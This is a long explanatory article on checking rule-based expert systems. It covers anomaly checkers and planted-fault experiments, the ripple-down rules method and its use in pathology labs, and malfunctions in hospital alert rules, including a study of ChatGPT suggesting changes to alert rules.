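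| System and purpose | Size | Redundancies | Conflicts | Circular chains | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU, fault diagnosis for NASA | 170 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TAPES, product selection | 230 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| DISPLAN, health care planning in Britain | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1, fault diagnosis for Bell Canada | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

That makes 118 anomalies in systems that had passed their developers' tests, but the sample is too small to show how common such anomalies were in general.

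One of NASA's rules, meant to detect a failure in equipment for astronauts, could never fire because it required a control called "aah" to be off while the gyro was on, and those settings were incompatible. The condition should have been "aah on". Testing would have exposed the mistake only if a test case had included that failure and the testers had noticed that the diagnosis was missing.

DISPLAN, which helped plan patients' care, had two rules about homeless patients that seem reasonable separately. One set "going home" to "no", and the other set every category in the home assessment to "irrelevant". "Going home" was one of those categories, so the system gave it two incompatible values. To notice the conflict, a reviewer would have had to read both rules and check the list of categories.

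Another DISPLAN fault was a circular chain. To determine whether an occupational therapist was helping a patient with mobility, the system had to determine whether the patient needed extra support. That depended on whether any service, including the occupational therapist, was already helping with mobility.

Many of the anomalies COVER reported were real errors, but some were not. In DMS1, it reported a missing rule for the case where a fuse had not blown but replacing it had solved the problem. A technician would never replace a fuse that hadn't blown, so no rule was necessary. Preece's table lists no gaps for DMS1, so it apparently leaves out false alarms like this one.

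DMS1 also had two rules for replacing circuit cards. One applied when four warning lamps were lit, and the other when three of those four were lit. The three-lamp rule also matched when all four lamps were lit, but the engine tried rules in the order they were listed, and the developers had put the four-lamp rule first. COVER flagged the pair because nothing in the rules showed that their order mattered. The developers could have made the order irrelevant by adding "and the fourth lamp is not lit" to the three-lamp rule. They decided against it to keep the rules simpler, so anyone who later rearranged them could change the system's advice.

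Preece and Shinghal found that the simplest checks were probably the most useful. Checking for conditions that nothing could satisfy and conclusions that nothing used took less than a minute per system, and the anomalies this found were usually real errors.

### Experiments with planted faults

Researchers planted known faults in rule bases and tried different ways of finding them, because counting the anomalies in a real system doesn't show how many faults a checker missed.

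Preece summarises an experiment at the University of Minnesota with 41 rules about making computer chips. A simple checker that compared pairs of rules found 19 to 38 per cent of the faults, depending on whether the researchers had introduced them in the specification, the design or the code. People who chose test cases based on what the system was supposed to do found 62 to 92 per cent. However, the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which is rarely true of industrial systems.

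Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (1997), tested three tools on a larger system, with 207 rules for managing satellite batteries. They made three copies of the system and had different people plant about 25 faults in each. One tool checked for inconsistencies, another checked for gaps, and the third generated and ran test cases. Each tool found roughly 30 per cent of the faults, but together they found more than 70 per cent because they tended to catch different ones. The gap checker, for example, was especially good at detecting deleted rules.

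Wrong numbers in rules were among the hardest faults to find. Neither checker could detect them, because a rule with the wrong threshold can still be consistent with all the others. The testing tool could have found them in principle, but it did not test values close to the thresholds.

The tools also required different amounts of human work. For each copy, people spent about two hours interpreting the consistency checker's results, four hours on the gap checker's, and two days on the test results. All three would take longer in practice, because the researchers used the original system in place of an expert to decide which reports were real faults, and a company checking a new system has no correct version to compare it with.

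The tools work better if experts declare which facts can't be true together, but this information can be hard to get. Two interviews with European Space Agency experts produced little of it, partly because the battery system had been built long before and the experts had trouble remembering the details.

In another experiment, researchers at SAIC, an American contractor, planted faults in two expert systems for nuclear power and had groups of developers and domain experts look for them. Both groups did significantly better with a checking tool than when they only read the rules. Preece concludes that manual inspection is unreliable, although a survey had found it to be the most common method of checking expert systems in business.

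### The number of combinations

The cytoxan table has eight rows because it covers three yes-or-no conditions. Each additional condition doubles the number of rows, so ten conditions need 1,024 rows and twenty need 1,048,576. Many of the rows would describe impossible cases, such as pregnant men. An expert would have to identify those rows or declare in advance which conditions can't occur together.

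ONCOCIN's tables stayed small because each covered only one value in one context. Dividing the rules this way does not keep the tables small for every rule base. Preece and colleagues had two rule bases, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which over 90 per cent of the rules set the same value. Almost all the rules in each would have ended up in one table.

COVER used two shortcuts to avoid listing every combination. It combined only conditions that already appeared together in a rule or a chain of rules. It also started with the smallest combinations and, once it had found a gap, did not list more detailed versions of it. In the cytoxan example, it would report a single gap for patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose and who are not in their first cycle after radiation, instead of listing combinations 4 and 8 separately. For a rule base with 144 rules and 49 conditions, each with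 three possible values, COVER examined about 11,000 combinations, while a complete table would have had about 2.4 × 10²³ rows.

Because of the first shortcut, COVER may miss a gap when two conditions interact in reality but no rule or chain connects them. It is therefore least reliable where the expert has overlooked a connection entirely.

In Decision Model and Notation, now a widely used standard for decision tables, authors specify what should happen when several rows match the same case. They can forbid overlaps or give some rows priority, much as ONCOCIN's developers labelled default rules. A checker can then tell a permitted overlap from an error.

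Logic-based tools translate the rules into formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true. The solver checks two dosing rules for a conflict by searching for a patient who meets the conditions of both but would get different doses. It checks for gaps by searching for a patient whom no rule covers. It either finds such a patient or proves that none exists, usually without trying every combination of values, and it can handle numerical thresholds directly. Difficult problems can still take too long to solve, and people must specify which cases are possible and which results are incompatible. Developers now use similar checks on policies drafted by language models.

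### Wrong rules that pass every check

These programs compare rules with one another and with any constraints people have declared, but not with patients' cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary point out that a fault need not produce an anomaly, and that even fully verified software may contain a wrong model of its subject. For example, a wrong threshold in Rule 1 need not create a conflict or a gap.

A checker also can't find a gap that involves a condition nobody has thought of. The dosing rules never mention dialysis, so a table of every combination of conditions would have no column for it.

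Default rules can also hide gaps. In combination 3 of the cytoxan table, the checker reported no fault because Rule 76 supplied a dose. But Rule 76 adds 50 to the previous dose, and combination 3 applies to the patient's first cycle of chemotherapy, when there may be no previous dose.

Another table published with the checker covers the drug DTIC. One rule gives 25 per cent of the normal dose if the white blood cell count is at least 1,500 but below 2,000, and another gives 50 per cent for the next range up. Where no rule applies, the default is 100 per cent. Neither rule covers counts below 1,500, so according to the table the patients with the fewest white cells would get the full dose. The checker found no problems because the default filled the gap. ONCOCIN may have had a separate rule that delayed treatment for these patients, and an oncologist would know to look for one.

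## 1985 to 2026: experts who review one case at a time

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, added comments to thyroid test reports to help family doctors use the results. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes it as one of the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use, which it did in 1984. According to Gaines and Compton's *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, it eventually had about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year. By then it had become hard to maintain, and its developers could add only about two rules a day.

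Paul Compton, who worked on the system, came to think the trouble lay in how knowledge engineers used what experts told them. Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, argue that experts never report how they reach a decision. Instead, they justify why it is correct, and the justification changes with the context. For instance, a physician might point to a high hormone level when asked why a patient has an underactive thyroid rather than a healthy one. The same physician might point out that the patient is otherwise well when asked why the problem isn't a passing effect of some other illness. Each answer is sound for the question asked, but problems begin when a knowledge engineer takes one out of context and makes it a rule for every patient.

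Clancey had wanted to record the reasons behind each rule, whereas Compton and Jansen wanted to record its context by storing the rule with the case that prompted it.

### Adding a rule as an exception

Their method, ripple-down rules, lets experts build a rule base while it is in use:

1. The program interprets a case and the expert reads its conclusion. If the conclusion is acceptable, nothing changes.
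2. If it is wrong, the expert chooses the right one.
3. The program finds the rule responsible and shows its cornerstone case, the real case that prompted an expert to add that rule, beside the new case.
4. The expert picks one or more features that distinguish the new case from the old one. These become the conditions of a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule to the faulty one as an exception, and stores the new case as its cornerstone case.

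The faulty rule stays in the system unchanged. The engine still tests it first, then its exceptions, and gives the conclusion of the last rule whose conditions hold.

Gaines and Compton give an example from thyroid testing, in which numbers stand for the diagnoses. Rule 2 gives diagnosis 32 if T3 and FTI, two measures of thyroid hormone, are both low. Rule 25 is an exception to rule 2 and gives diagnosis 11 instead if TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high.

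In the first correction, patient 41 has low T3, low FTI and high TSH, so the program gives diagnosis 11, but the expert wants diagnosis 15. The cornerstone case for Rule 25 is patient 25, who had the same three results. The two patients' records differ in a few other fields, including one that marks patient 41 as sick. The expert picks "sick" as the condition for a new rule.

The second correction concerns patient 79, who also has low T3 and low FTI but no TSH result. Rule 25 therefore fails, and the program falls back on diagnosis 32 from Rule 2, but the expert wants diagnosis 14. Unlike patient 2, patient 79 has no TSH result and has an entry for hypothyroidism (an underactive thyroid). The expert uses both differences as conditions and adds a third, "sick", which is true of both patients and so only makes the rule narrower.

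| Rule | When the engine tests it | Conditions | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | After an earlier rule fails | T3 low, FTI low | 32 |
| 25 | If Rule 2 holds | TSH high | 11 |
| 41 (new) | If Rule 25 holds | Sick | 15 |
| 79 (new) | If Rule 2 holds and Rule 25 fails | TSH missing, hypothyroid, sick | 14 |

Rule 41, "if the patient is sick, give diagnosis 15", is false on its own. It has to be read with the rules above it, so its full condition is that T3 and FTI are low, TSH is high and the patient is sick. Ripple-down rules don't need to be true in every context, which Heckerman and Horvitz had shown to be very hard for uncertain rules. The engine applies each rule only in its fixed context.

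This also limits the damage a new rule can do. Rule 41 can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have ended at Rule 25. In R1, a programmer had to search for every rule that might match at the same time as a new one. Here the structure makes that search unnecessary, and the expert only has to decide whether being sick is the right distinction. Gaines and Compton report that rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 in this form reduced it to about 550 simpler rules, and that developers could then add ten rules an hour.

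### Reports that need several conclusions

A laboratory report may need separate comments on a patient's thyroid, cholesterol and diabetes. Later versions of the method allow several conclusions per case. This makes the check on old cases more demanding, because a new top-level rule could apply to any of them.

In *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, Preston, Compton and colleagues demonstrate the procedure with a toy program that gives advice about the weather. The program recommends a raincoat because the rainfall is high, but the user would rather have shorts and an umbrella because the day is hot with little wind. The correction requires one new rule for shorts, one for the umbrella, and a "stopping rule" that blocks the raincoat when it is hot. For each rule, the program looks for cornerstone cases whose conclusions the rule would change, and displays the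 first one it finds. The user can add a condition that excludes the old case, or decide that the new conclusion suits it too. The button that installs the rules stays inactive until the user has dealt with every such case.

A large rule base could have thousands of cornerstone cases, but Preston and colleagues report that experts usually write a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of them. TEIRESIAS had rerun only the patient case that prompted the change.

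The check can miss errors because the program stores a case only when it leads to a correction. Suppose that ten sick patients had passed through Rule 25 before patient 41 and had correctly received diagnosis 11. None of them prompted a new rule, so the program kept none of their records. Rule 41 would give the next patient like them diagnosis 15, and the expert would get no warning. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* and mention Brian Gaines's proposal to store every case and check new rules against all of them.

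### PEIRS and the commercial laboratories

The first large test was PEIRS, which generated comments on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* reports that a pathology registrar, a physician training as a specialist, built about 2,000 rules for it, only 200 of them before it went into use. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of the laboratory's roughly 500 daily reports. A pathologist checked the comments, so the person most likely to notice a mistake could also correct the rules. PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not exchange cases with it.

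Members of the PEIRS group went on to found Pacific Knowledge Systems, which sold the method to other laboratories. *Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2006), by Compton, Peters and colleagues, reports that pathologists at one of these laboratories added over 16,000 rules while the system interpreted 6 million cases, or about one rule for every 375 cases. Each rule took them 77 seconds on average, which comes to about 340 hours in total. Compton has a small shareholding in the company, and so a financial interest in the method, but the figures come from records of routine use rather than a demonstration.

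The speed is plausible because by the time pathologists object to a comment, they have usually noticed the feature that makes it wrong and only have to select it on the screen. Richards adds that the time per rule did not rise with the size of the rule base, even when it contained thousands of rules. XCON's maintainers had the opposite experience. But the 77 seconds only covers dealing with one patient and any stored cases that the program displays. It doesn't include time to consider how the rule will treat future patients.

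Experts kept adding rules for years, according to *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), which used the company's logs. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes one rule base that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Writing rules for it took about 28 hours in the first year and ten or fewer in each later year. The decline suggests that fewer cases needed correction, but the experts may also have been looking at fewer cases.

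### Reports that nobody checks

A laboratory saves little time if a pathologist has to read every comment, so the software lets experts release some reports automatically. Compton (2013) describes the process in *Auto-Validation with RippleDown®*, a paper for the company. The program counts how often staff have accepted each comment unchanged. Once the expert is satisfied with the record for a type of report, they set a percentage for automatic release, and the program picks the remaining reports at random for a person to check. In one rule base, the overall rate of automatic release rose to 14 per cent after about 2,000 cases, 40 per cent after 4,000 and 80 per cent after 8,000.

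Random checks are good at finding common faults but slow to find rare ones. If an expert lets 95 per cent of one type of report go out unchecked and the comment is wrong for one patient in 1,000, a checker will see the fault about once in every 20,000 reports produced. By then, wrong comments on about 19 other patients will have gone out.

Compton's data cover 12 laboratories and 185 rule bases between April and September 2011. Of 7.5 million reports, 85.4 per cent went out with no human check. People checked the other 1.1 million and changed 9.7 per cent of them. That is about 1.5 per cent of all reports, but it is not an error rate, because nobody checked the remaining 6.4 million for errors.

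Compton argues that the unchecked reports are the safest ones, because experts release only those with a good record. The evidence is mixed. In 23 rule bases where automatic release had just begun, staff changed a growing share of the reports they still checked, as one would expect if the safe ones were no longer included. But staff changed a similar share, 10.6 per cent, in rule bases with no automatic release. Those rule bases tended to cover specialised subjects, so the comparison is inconclusive.

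The records count a comment as correct if the pathologist was willing to send it, whether or not it was medically right. A report counts as rejected even if a trainee only reworded an accurate comment or a technician only deleted an internal note, such as a reminder to repeat a test. Compton therefore prefers to count how often the senior expert writes a new rule, which happened for only 3.5 per cent of the rejected reports, or roughly 3,700 times. This measure excludes trivial edits, but it also excludes any mistake that the checker missed or the senior expert shared.

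Such logs can be hard to interpret. In one rule base, the rate of rejected reports fell to zero although nobody had added any more rules. Compton suggests that staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making, but the log would look the same if they had begun to read less carefully.

In studies of Valab, an older system that decides whether laboratory results need a human check, specialists independently judged the same reports. Compton recounts that individual specialists would have released 75 to 95 per cent of them. In one study, Valab released 29 per cent of the reports that the specialists' consensus would have held back. Specialists who disagree this much about which reports need attention would probably also disagree about when a comment is good enough to send unread.

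There is some evidence that the comments help patients. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* cites a 2016 study in which comments that recommended seeing a specialist led to more diagnoses of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited form of high cholesterol. This validates one kind of comment by a measure other than a pathologist's approval, but it isn't evidence about the thousands of other rules.

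### Patients who have not come in yet

Reviewing real cases can expose omissions that a reader of the rules would miss, such as the missing dialysis rule in the dosing example. With ripple-down rules, a kidney specialist who read the recommendation for the first dialysis patient could object and add an exception immediately. This works only if such a patient turns up and a specialist reads the recommendation and notices the problem before anyone acts on it.

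Compton and colleagues doubt that checking a rule base for completeness is much use in practice. Most possible combinations of findings may never occur, and experts start to speculate when they have to judge patients unlike any they have seen. This argument is reasonable for a laboratory, where a missing rule usually means a missing comment and can be added later. It is weaker for a system that sets drug doses, where the first patient with a rare combination may be harmed.

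Their own solution was to have the program warn the expert about unusual cases. For each path through the rules, it records the range of values seen so far for every test and every other item in the record. If a new patient falls outside any of these ranges, the program flags the case for a human to check. When an expert rebuilt a 600-rule medical system by hand with this feature, the program warned about every mistake it made, but it also gave unnecessary warnings for about 40 per cent of cases.

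Compton and colleagues then ran larger tests with a simulated expert, a program that used a rule base built by machine learning to choose the conditions for new rules.

| Test | Share of the system's errors that came without a warning |
|---|---|
| Thyroid cases, all errors corrected | 8% |
| Thyroid cases, only errors with a warning corrected | 14% |
| Chess endgames, all errors corrected | 19% |
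| Noughts and crosses, all errors corrected | 28% |

The second row is closest to a laboratory where people look only at the cases the program picks out. The system made errors in 2.8 per cent of the 21,822 thyroid cases, so errors without a warning came to about 0.4 per cent of all cases. A person would have had to check 17 or 18 per cent of the cases. This is a good result for a system that started with no rules. Most of the errors without a warning that Compton and colleagues examined by hand involved patients with several slightly abnormal results. Each result was within the range already seen, and the program could not detect that the combination was new because it looked at one value at a time. Recording pairs or larger groups of values would catch more such patients but would also cause more false alarms.

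### The rule base as a whole

Preston and colleagues remark that an expert can add rules without browsing the rule base. This makes the method quick, but it also means that a rule base can grow to thousands of rules without anyone having read it through. The largest one in use has about 16,000 rules. An expert who wanted to know everything it might conclude about, say, pregnant patients would have to collect conditions from many separate branches. The same mistake may also need correcting in several places. In an example from Richards, one rule identifies frogs by their croak and another by their diet, so a toad that meets both descriptions needs an exception under each rule. Commercial versions can add the second exception automatically.

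Changing a shared definition can affect rules in different branches. Preston and colleagues describe rules that refer to a "high" TSH, defined once as a value above 6. An expert can refine this for borderline patients by adding an exception with a different number. But if a laboratory changed the definition, for example after buying a new analyser, every rule that used the word would change too. Preston and colleagues considered this an interesting research problem but not a pressing one.

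The method's most important restriction is that, in a simple ripple-down system, no rule uses another rule's conclusion as a condition. The engine goes through the rules once, so an old case keeps following the same path. This suits tasks such as commenting on test results, but it suits R1's task badly because the position of one component affects where the others can go. Compton and colleagues proposed a way to handle tasks like R1's but had not yet tested it. Another version of the method let experts define a concept in one set of rules and use it in others. Richards reports that its designers had trouble keeping the rule base consistent when somebody altered a single concept, the difficulty that ripple-down rules had avoided.

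### Use since 2024

Pacific Knowledge Systems is now part of Beamtree, an Australian health data company that sells the software as RippleDown. According to Beamtree's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), laboratories in 24 countries use it. In Australia and New Zealand it processed 20.4 million episodes of care in the year to June 2025, and on average 95 per cent of reports went out automatically. The share of reports a person reads appears to have fallen from about one in seven in 2011 to one in twenty, although the company's 2011 figures came from a different group of laboratories. Beamtree's *BMT FY26 Full-Year Investor Update* (2026) lists RippleDown among the products in which the company plans to concentrate its investment. Other firms have used the method to advise pharmacists on drug interactions and to recommend products to shoppers.

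*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) applies the method outside classification, to a simulated city disaster where a program sends fire crews, ambulances and police to different sites. When a human trainer disagrees with a decision, the trainer takes over and shows the program what to do, and the program builds a rule for similar situations. The new version could handle about ten times as many goals as its predecessor, whose rules programmers had written by hand.

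The idea of turning corrections into lasting rules has reappeared in work on language models, though not under its earlier name. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about clinical trials. The researchers simulated expert corrections by giving the system the right answers to 299 questions, which it used to write 24 small programs for deriving values. On 1,201 new questions, the share of answers with every row correct rose from 67.1 to 75.8 per cent.

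The system's score on a group of 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs fell from 100 per cent to 5.9 per cent when it reused a rule it had learned from a neighbouring group. A ripple-down system would have shown the expert this conflict before installing the rule, but only if one of the 17 questions was already a cornerstone case. The system had been answering them all correctly, so none would have prompted the correction that makes a case a cornerstone.

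## 1990 to 2026: errors in the rules of hospitals and benefit offices

In a laboratory that uses ripple-down rules, the pathologist who notices a wrong comment can correct the rule behind it. Hospitals and benefit offices usually divide this work. A specialist or committee approves a rule, an analyst enters it into the software, and a physician or caseworker who has never read the rule acts on the result. The physician or caseworker may not know that a rule caused the problems they see, and the people who could recognise the fault in the rule may never hear about them.

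### How clinicians write and approve alert rules

Many hospital rules produce alerts, messages that appear while a clinician is using a patient's electronic record. An alert might warn of a drug allergy or an overdue test. Arden Syntax, a language for writing such rules, is named after the Arden Homestead in New York State, where researchers met in 1989 to agree on a format that hospitals could share. It became a US standard in 1992. Each rule has its own text file, called a medical logic module, which covers a single medical decision.

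The example below is invented and slightly simplified. It concerns amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats that can disturb the thyroid gland.

```
data:
  first_dose := read first {start date, drug 40};
  last_test  := read last {thyroid test result};
logic:
  if first_dose occurred before 1 year ago
    and (last_test is null or last_test occurred before 1 year ago)
  then conclude true;
action:
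  write "Thyroid test due";
```

A physician who has never programmed can follow the rule's logic, which checks whether the patient started amiodarone more than a year ago and has had no thyroid test in the past year. The physician can't check the text in curly braces, which directs the software to the right part of the patient's record. Hospitals store their records differently, so under the standard each hospital writes this text itself. Only someone who knows the hospital's database can confirm that drug 40 is amiodarone.

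A module also lists its author and the specialist responsible for the medical content, and has fields for the rule's purpose, an explanation and references. These fields meet part of Clancey's complaint about MYCIN if someone fills them in.

Many hospitals write their rules in the editor that comes with their records software, but specialists still approve the content. *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System* (2023) describes one procedure. Pharmacists propose a rule based on guidelines, official drug information or their own practice. The rest of the pharmacy team and a committee of pharmacists, physicians, pharmacologists and medical biologists then review it. They decide how serious the alert is, what the pharmacist should do about it, and which conditions trigger it, such as a blood potassium threshold of 5 millimoles per litre. At Brigham and Women's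 Hospital in Boston, pharmacists and nurses sit on the groups that govern alerts, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

In February 2013 Adam Wright, a researcher at Brigham and Women's, was demonstrating the hospital's records system, using its amiodarone alert as an example. The alert did not appear for several test patients who had taken the drug for more than a year and had never had a thyroid test. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) traced the fault to November 2009, when the system's internal code for amiodarone had changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody had updated the rule, which still checked for 40.

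Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert still worked for them. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have appeared in their first year anyway. After that, the daily number of alerts fell gradually as some patients stopped the drug and others started it.

Wright's team then plotted the daily counts for all 201 active alerts. One reminded clinicians to order a lead test for two-year-olds, as part of the regular testing that Massachusetts law requires. That alert had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, one about the child's sex and one about smoking, without specifying which answers would satisfy them. The software treated both conditions as false, so the rule could never fire.

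The hospital required its knowledge engineers to record every edit in a separate log, but the log showed no change to this rule since 2006. An automatic log had captured the edits, but because of a software fault, the team could not reconstruct their dates or order. The team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule had contained. By then somebody had removed the two conditions, again without recording it. Wright and his colleagues suspect that a knowledge engineer had meant to edit a different rule and opened this one by mistake.

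They also investigated two faults that produced too many alerts. The table gives their estimates for all four.

| Alert | What went wrong | Effect on the number of alerts | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 missing | More than three years | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added two stray conditions | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers, after it had ended |
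| All reminders | A software upgrade changed how the system handled them | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Drugs such as aspirin for patients with coronary artery disease | An outside service stopped recognising these drugs | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

The team made these estimates by projecting the normal number of alerts from the periods before and after each fault. The number of patients affected was smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times. The team did not establish whether any of these patients was harmed.

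Reading the rules would have exposed only the fault in the lead rule. Any paediatrician would have asked why a rule for two-year-olds mentioned smoking. A program that searches for conditions nothing can satisfy, like those Preece and Shinghal tested, might also have flagged it. But nobody had a reason to reread a rule that was supposed to be unchanged. A physician would have approved the amiodarone rule because its medical content was correct. A programmer would have had to compare the drug code in that rule with the current drug list to find the fault.

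In the other two cases the rules were sound. A programmer tidying the software had added a command to prevent variable names from clashing, and the record of a healthy two-month-old boy then displayed reminders for a mammogram and a Pap smear. Users complained at once about these absurd alerts. They are much less likely to report a missing alert, partly because people who see many alerts and routinely dismiss them are unlikely to notice when one disappears. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) notes that clinicians accept most alerts less than 10 per cent of the time.

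### How common the faults are

Wright and his colleagues also surveyed a mailing list of chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Twenty-four had learned of a problem from users' reports, but only nine had found one through ongoing testing. Eighteen had little or no confidence that their checks would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The sample was small, and people who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply.

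*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), a larger study, covers 68 malfunctions from 14 sites across the United States. Wright, Ai and colleagues collected them by interviewing staff at five organisations, appealing for reports, and examining alert counts and the comments that clinicians type when they dismiss an alert. The rule had been faulty since its first day in use in 37 cases and had worked properly at first in the other 31.

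Users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions, and reviews of alert counts exposed 17. Testing found only five, but this count understates its value because the researchers left out most faults that hospitals had caught before putting a rule into use, many of them through testing. In 33 cases the alert appeared when it shouldn't have, and in 18 it failed to appear when it should. The second number is probably too low, because users seldom report missing alerts. At one hospital, an outside service that assessed orders for scans stopped returning results for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor detected the failure.

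### Three causes of error

Wright and colleagues list ten causes, which fit roughly into three groups according to what a reviewer would have to check.

| Cause | Cases | Example | Who or what can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule misstates its source, such as a guideline or the expert's intention | 28 | An analyst enters 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for chlamydia screening | A specialist who compares the finished rule with the source; a tester who tries patients on either side of each limit |
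| The rule is correct, but its input codes or data have changed | 20 | The pharmacy adds a new brand of a drug to its list, and nobody adds it to the rule | A programmer with a list of the rules that use each code; a monitor that counts alerts |
| An edit has an unintended effect | 20 | An engineer corrects a shared definition of heart disease for one rule and breaks another | A programmer who retests every rule after each change; a complete record of edits |

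In 14 of the 28 errors in the first group, an analyst entered a sound design incorrectly. In 11, the design itself was wrong, and in the other three, the text of an alert did not match its logic. A programmer can find an entry error by comparing the rule with its written specification. This comparison won't reveal a design error, because the rule and the specification agree. For example, one expert designed a rule for patients on any form of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but listed only the codes for the ordinary form. Another specialist might notice that low-molecular-weight heparin was missing, especially if the review displayed drug names as well as codes.

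Alert counts are less useful for finding a rule that has been wrong from the start, because there is no normal count to compare against unless somebody has estimated how many patients should trigger the rule.

A specialist who rereads a rule every year can still miss a fault caused by a change in input codes or data. When one medical centre added Equetro, a new brand of the drug carbamazepine, to the list of drugs that physicians could order, its alert for monitoring carbamazepine levels still covered only the older brands. Physicians switched to Equetro, and an analyst discovered the fault after noticing a sudden dip in prescriptions for an older brand. The same kind of change can cause unnecessary alerts. When a laboratory gave its thyroid test a new code, an alert began recommending the test for patients who had just had it. A change of format, such as recording weight in kilograms instead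 of pounds, can have similar effects. This group of faults also includes four failures of outside services.

Ten of the 20 unintended effects of edits were defects in the records software itself, which almost always appeared after an upgrade. Another seven occurred when staff moved rules between computer systems, usually from a test system to the live system that clinicians use. Some hospitals had to rebuild each rule by hand on the second system, so the rule that ran was not necessarily the one reviewers had approved and tested. Some also prohibited testing on the live system, the only place where they could have confirmed that the rule worked.

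Ripple-down rules limit the effects of an edit by restricting each new rule to a fixed context and checking the edit against stored cases. The records system at Brigham and Women's had no equivalent safeguards. After an edit, staff tested only the rule they had meant to change, so they would not have noticed damage to other rules.

### What hospitals can do about it

After the four faults in Boston, Wright and colleagues recommended that hospitals retest existing rules after every major upgrade or change to a rule. They also recommended that each rule be tested by someone other than the analyst who built it, and that the people who manage drug and laboratory codes warn the people who manage rules.

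Wright, Ash and colleagues (2018), in *Best practices for preventing malfunctions in rule-based clinical decision support alerts*, asked a panel of experts which precautions mattered most. The researchers started with 72 practices drawn from interviews and earlier studies. In the first round, 28 experts helped reduce these to 47, ranging from rule design to monitoring and staffing. In the second, 25 of them rated how important and how feasible each practice was. The researchers describe the final list as an ideal that not every hospital has the staff or money to achieve. The most thorough methods require a data warehouse, a large database for analysing records from across the organisation. The panel also asked how hospitals and software vendors should share responsibility. The study collected the recommendations of experienced people and did not measure how many malfunctions the practices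 prevent.

Hospitals have continued to find similar faults. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine that involved how a patient takes a drug. A common cause was a list that included routes, such as nasal spray, that don't deliver the drug to the whole body. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) reports eight malfunctions in a single alert, which recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Most came from errors in design or data entry, even though the alert was being studied in a trial. The researchers traced them mainly through feedback from clinicians and by reading patients' records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes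 a routine method, developed at the Mayo Clinic, for finding and correcting faulty alerts without waiting for complaints.

### Language models as reviewers of alert rules

Reviewing alerts takes a lot of specialists' time. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 24 physicians and informatics specialists took part in a programme that eliminated about 70,000 unnecessary alerts a week, or 15 per cent. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, Wright and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could help with this work.

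Researchers chose seven alerts that people had already reviewed in the Vanderbilt programme. For each alert, they gave ChatGPT a description and the current conditions, and asked it for more groups of patients for whom the alert should not appear. For some alerts, they also asked for additional drugs or diagnoses. Five specialists then rated 36 suggestions from ChatGPT and 29 from the human reviewers, without knowing the source of each.

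ChatGPT produced nine of the 20 highest-rated suggestions. On a five-point scale, its suggestions averaged 2.7 for usefulness, compared with 3.5 for those from people. When the specialists rated whether they could accept a suggestion without editing it, ChatGPT's averaged 1.8 and people's averaged 2.8. The two sources scored about the same for relevance.

ChatGPT was best at filling gaps in medical lists. For an alert meant to stop physicians from ordering live vaccines for patients with weakened immune systems, it suggested adding drugs such as rituximab and infliximab to the rule. It also suggested "etanerfigut", a drug that does not exist. The human reviewers knew more about the hospital. Their highest-rated suggestion was that fellows (physicians in specialist training) should also see an alert about nausea after surgery. They also pointed out that this alert checked for previous nausea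 in only one part of the record, although the anaesthetist's notes might mention it too. ChatGPT only suggested including patients who had been sick after earlier operations, which the alert already did.

ChatGPT also suggested excluding patients receiving chemotherapy or radiation from the vaccine alert. Taken literally, this would turn off the alert for some of the patients it is meant to protect. The specialists gave the suggestion 4.5 for usefulness, presumably because chemotherapy is relevant to the decision, but only 2.6 for acceptance without edits. A wrong exclusion would be particularly hard to detect later, because it prevents alerts from appearing.

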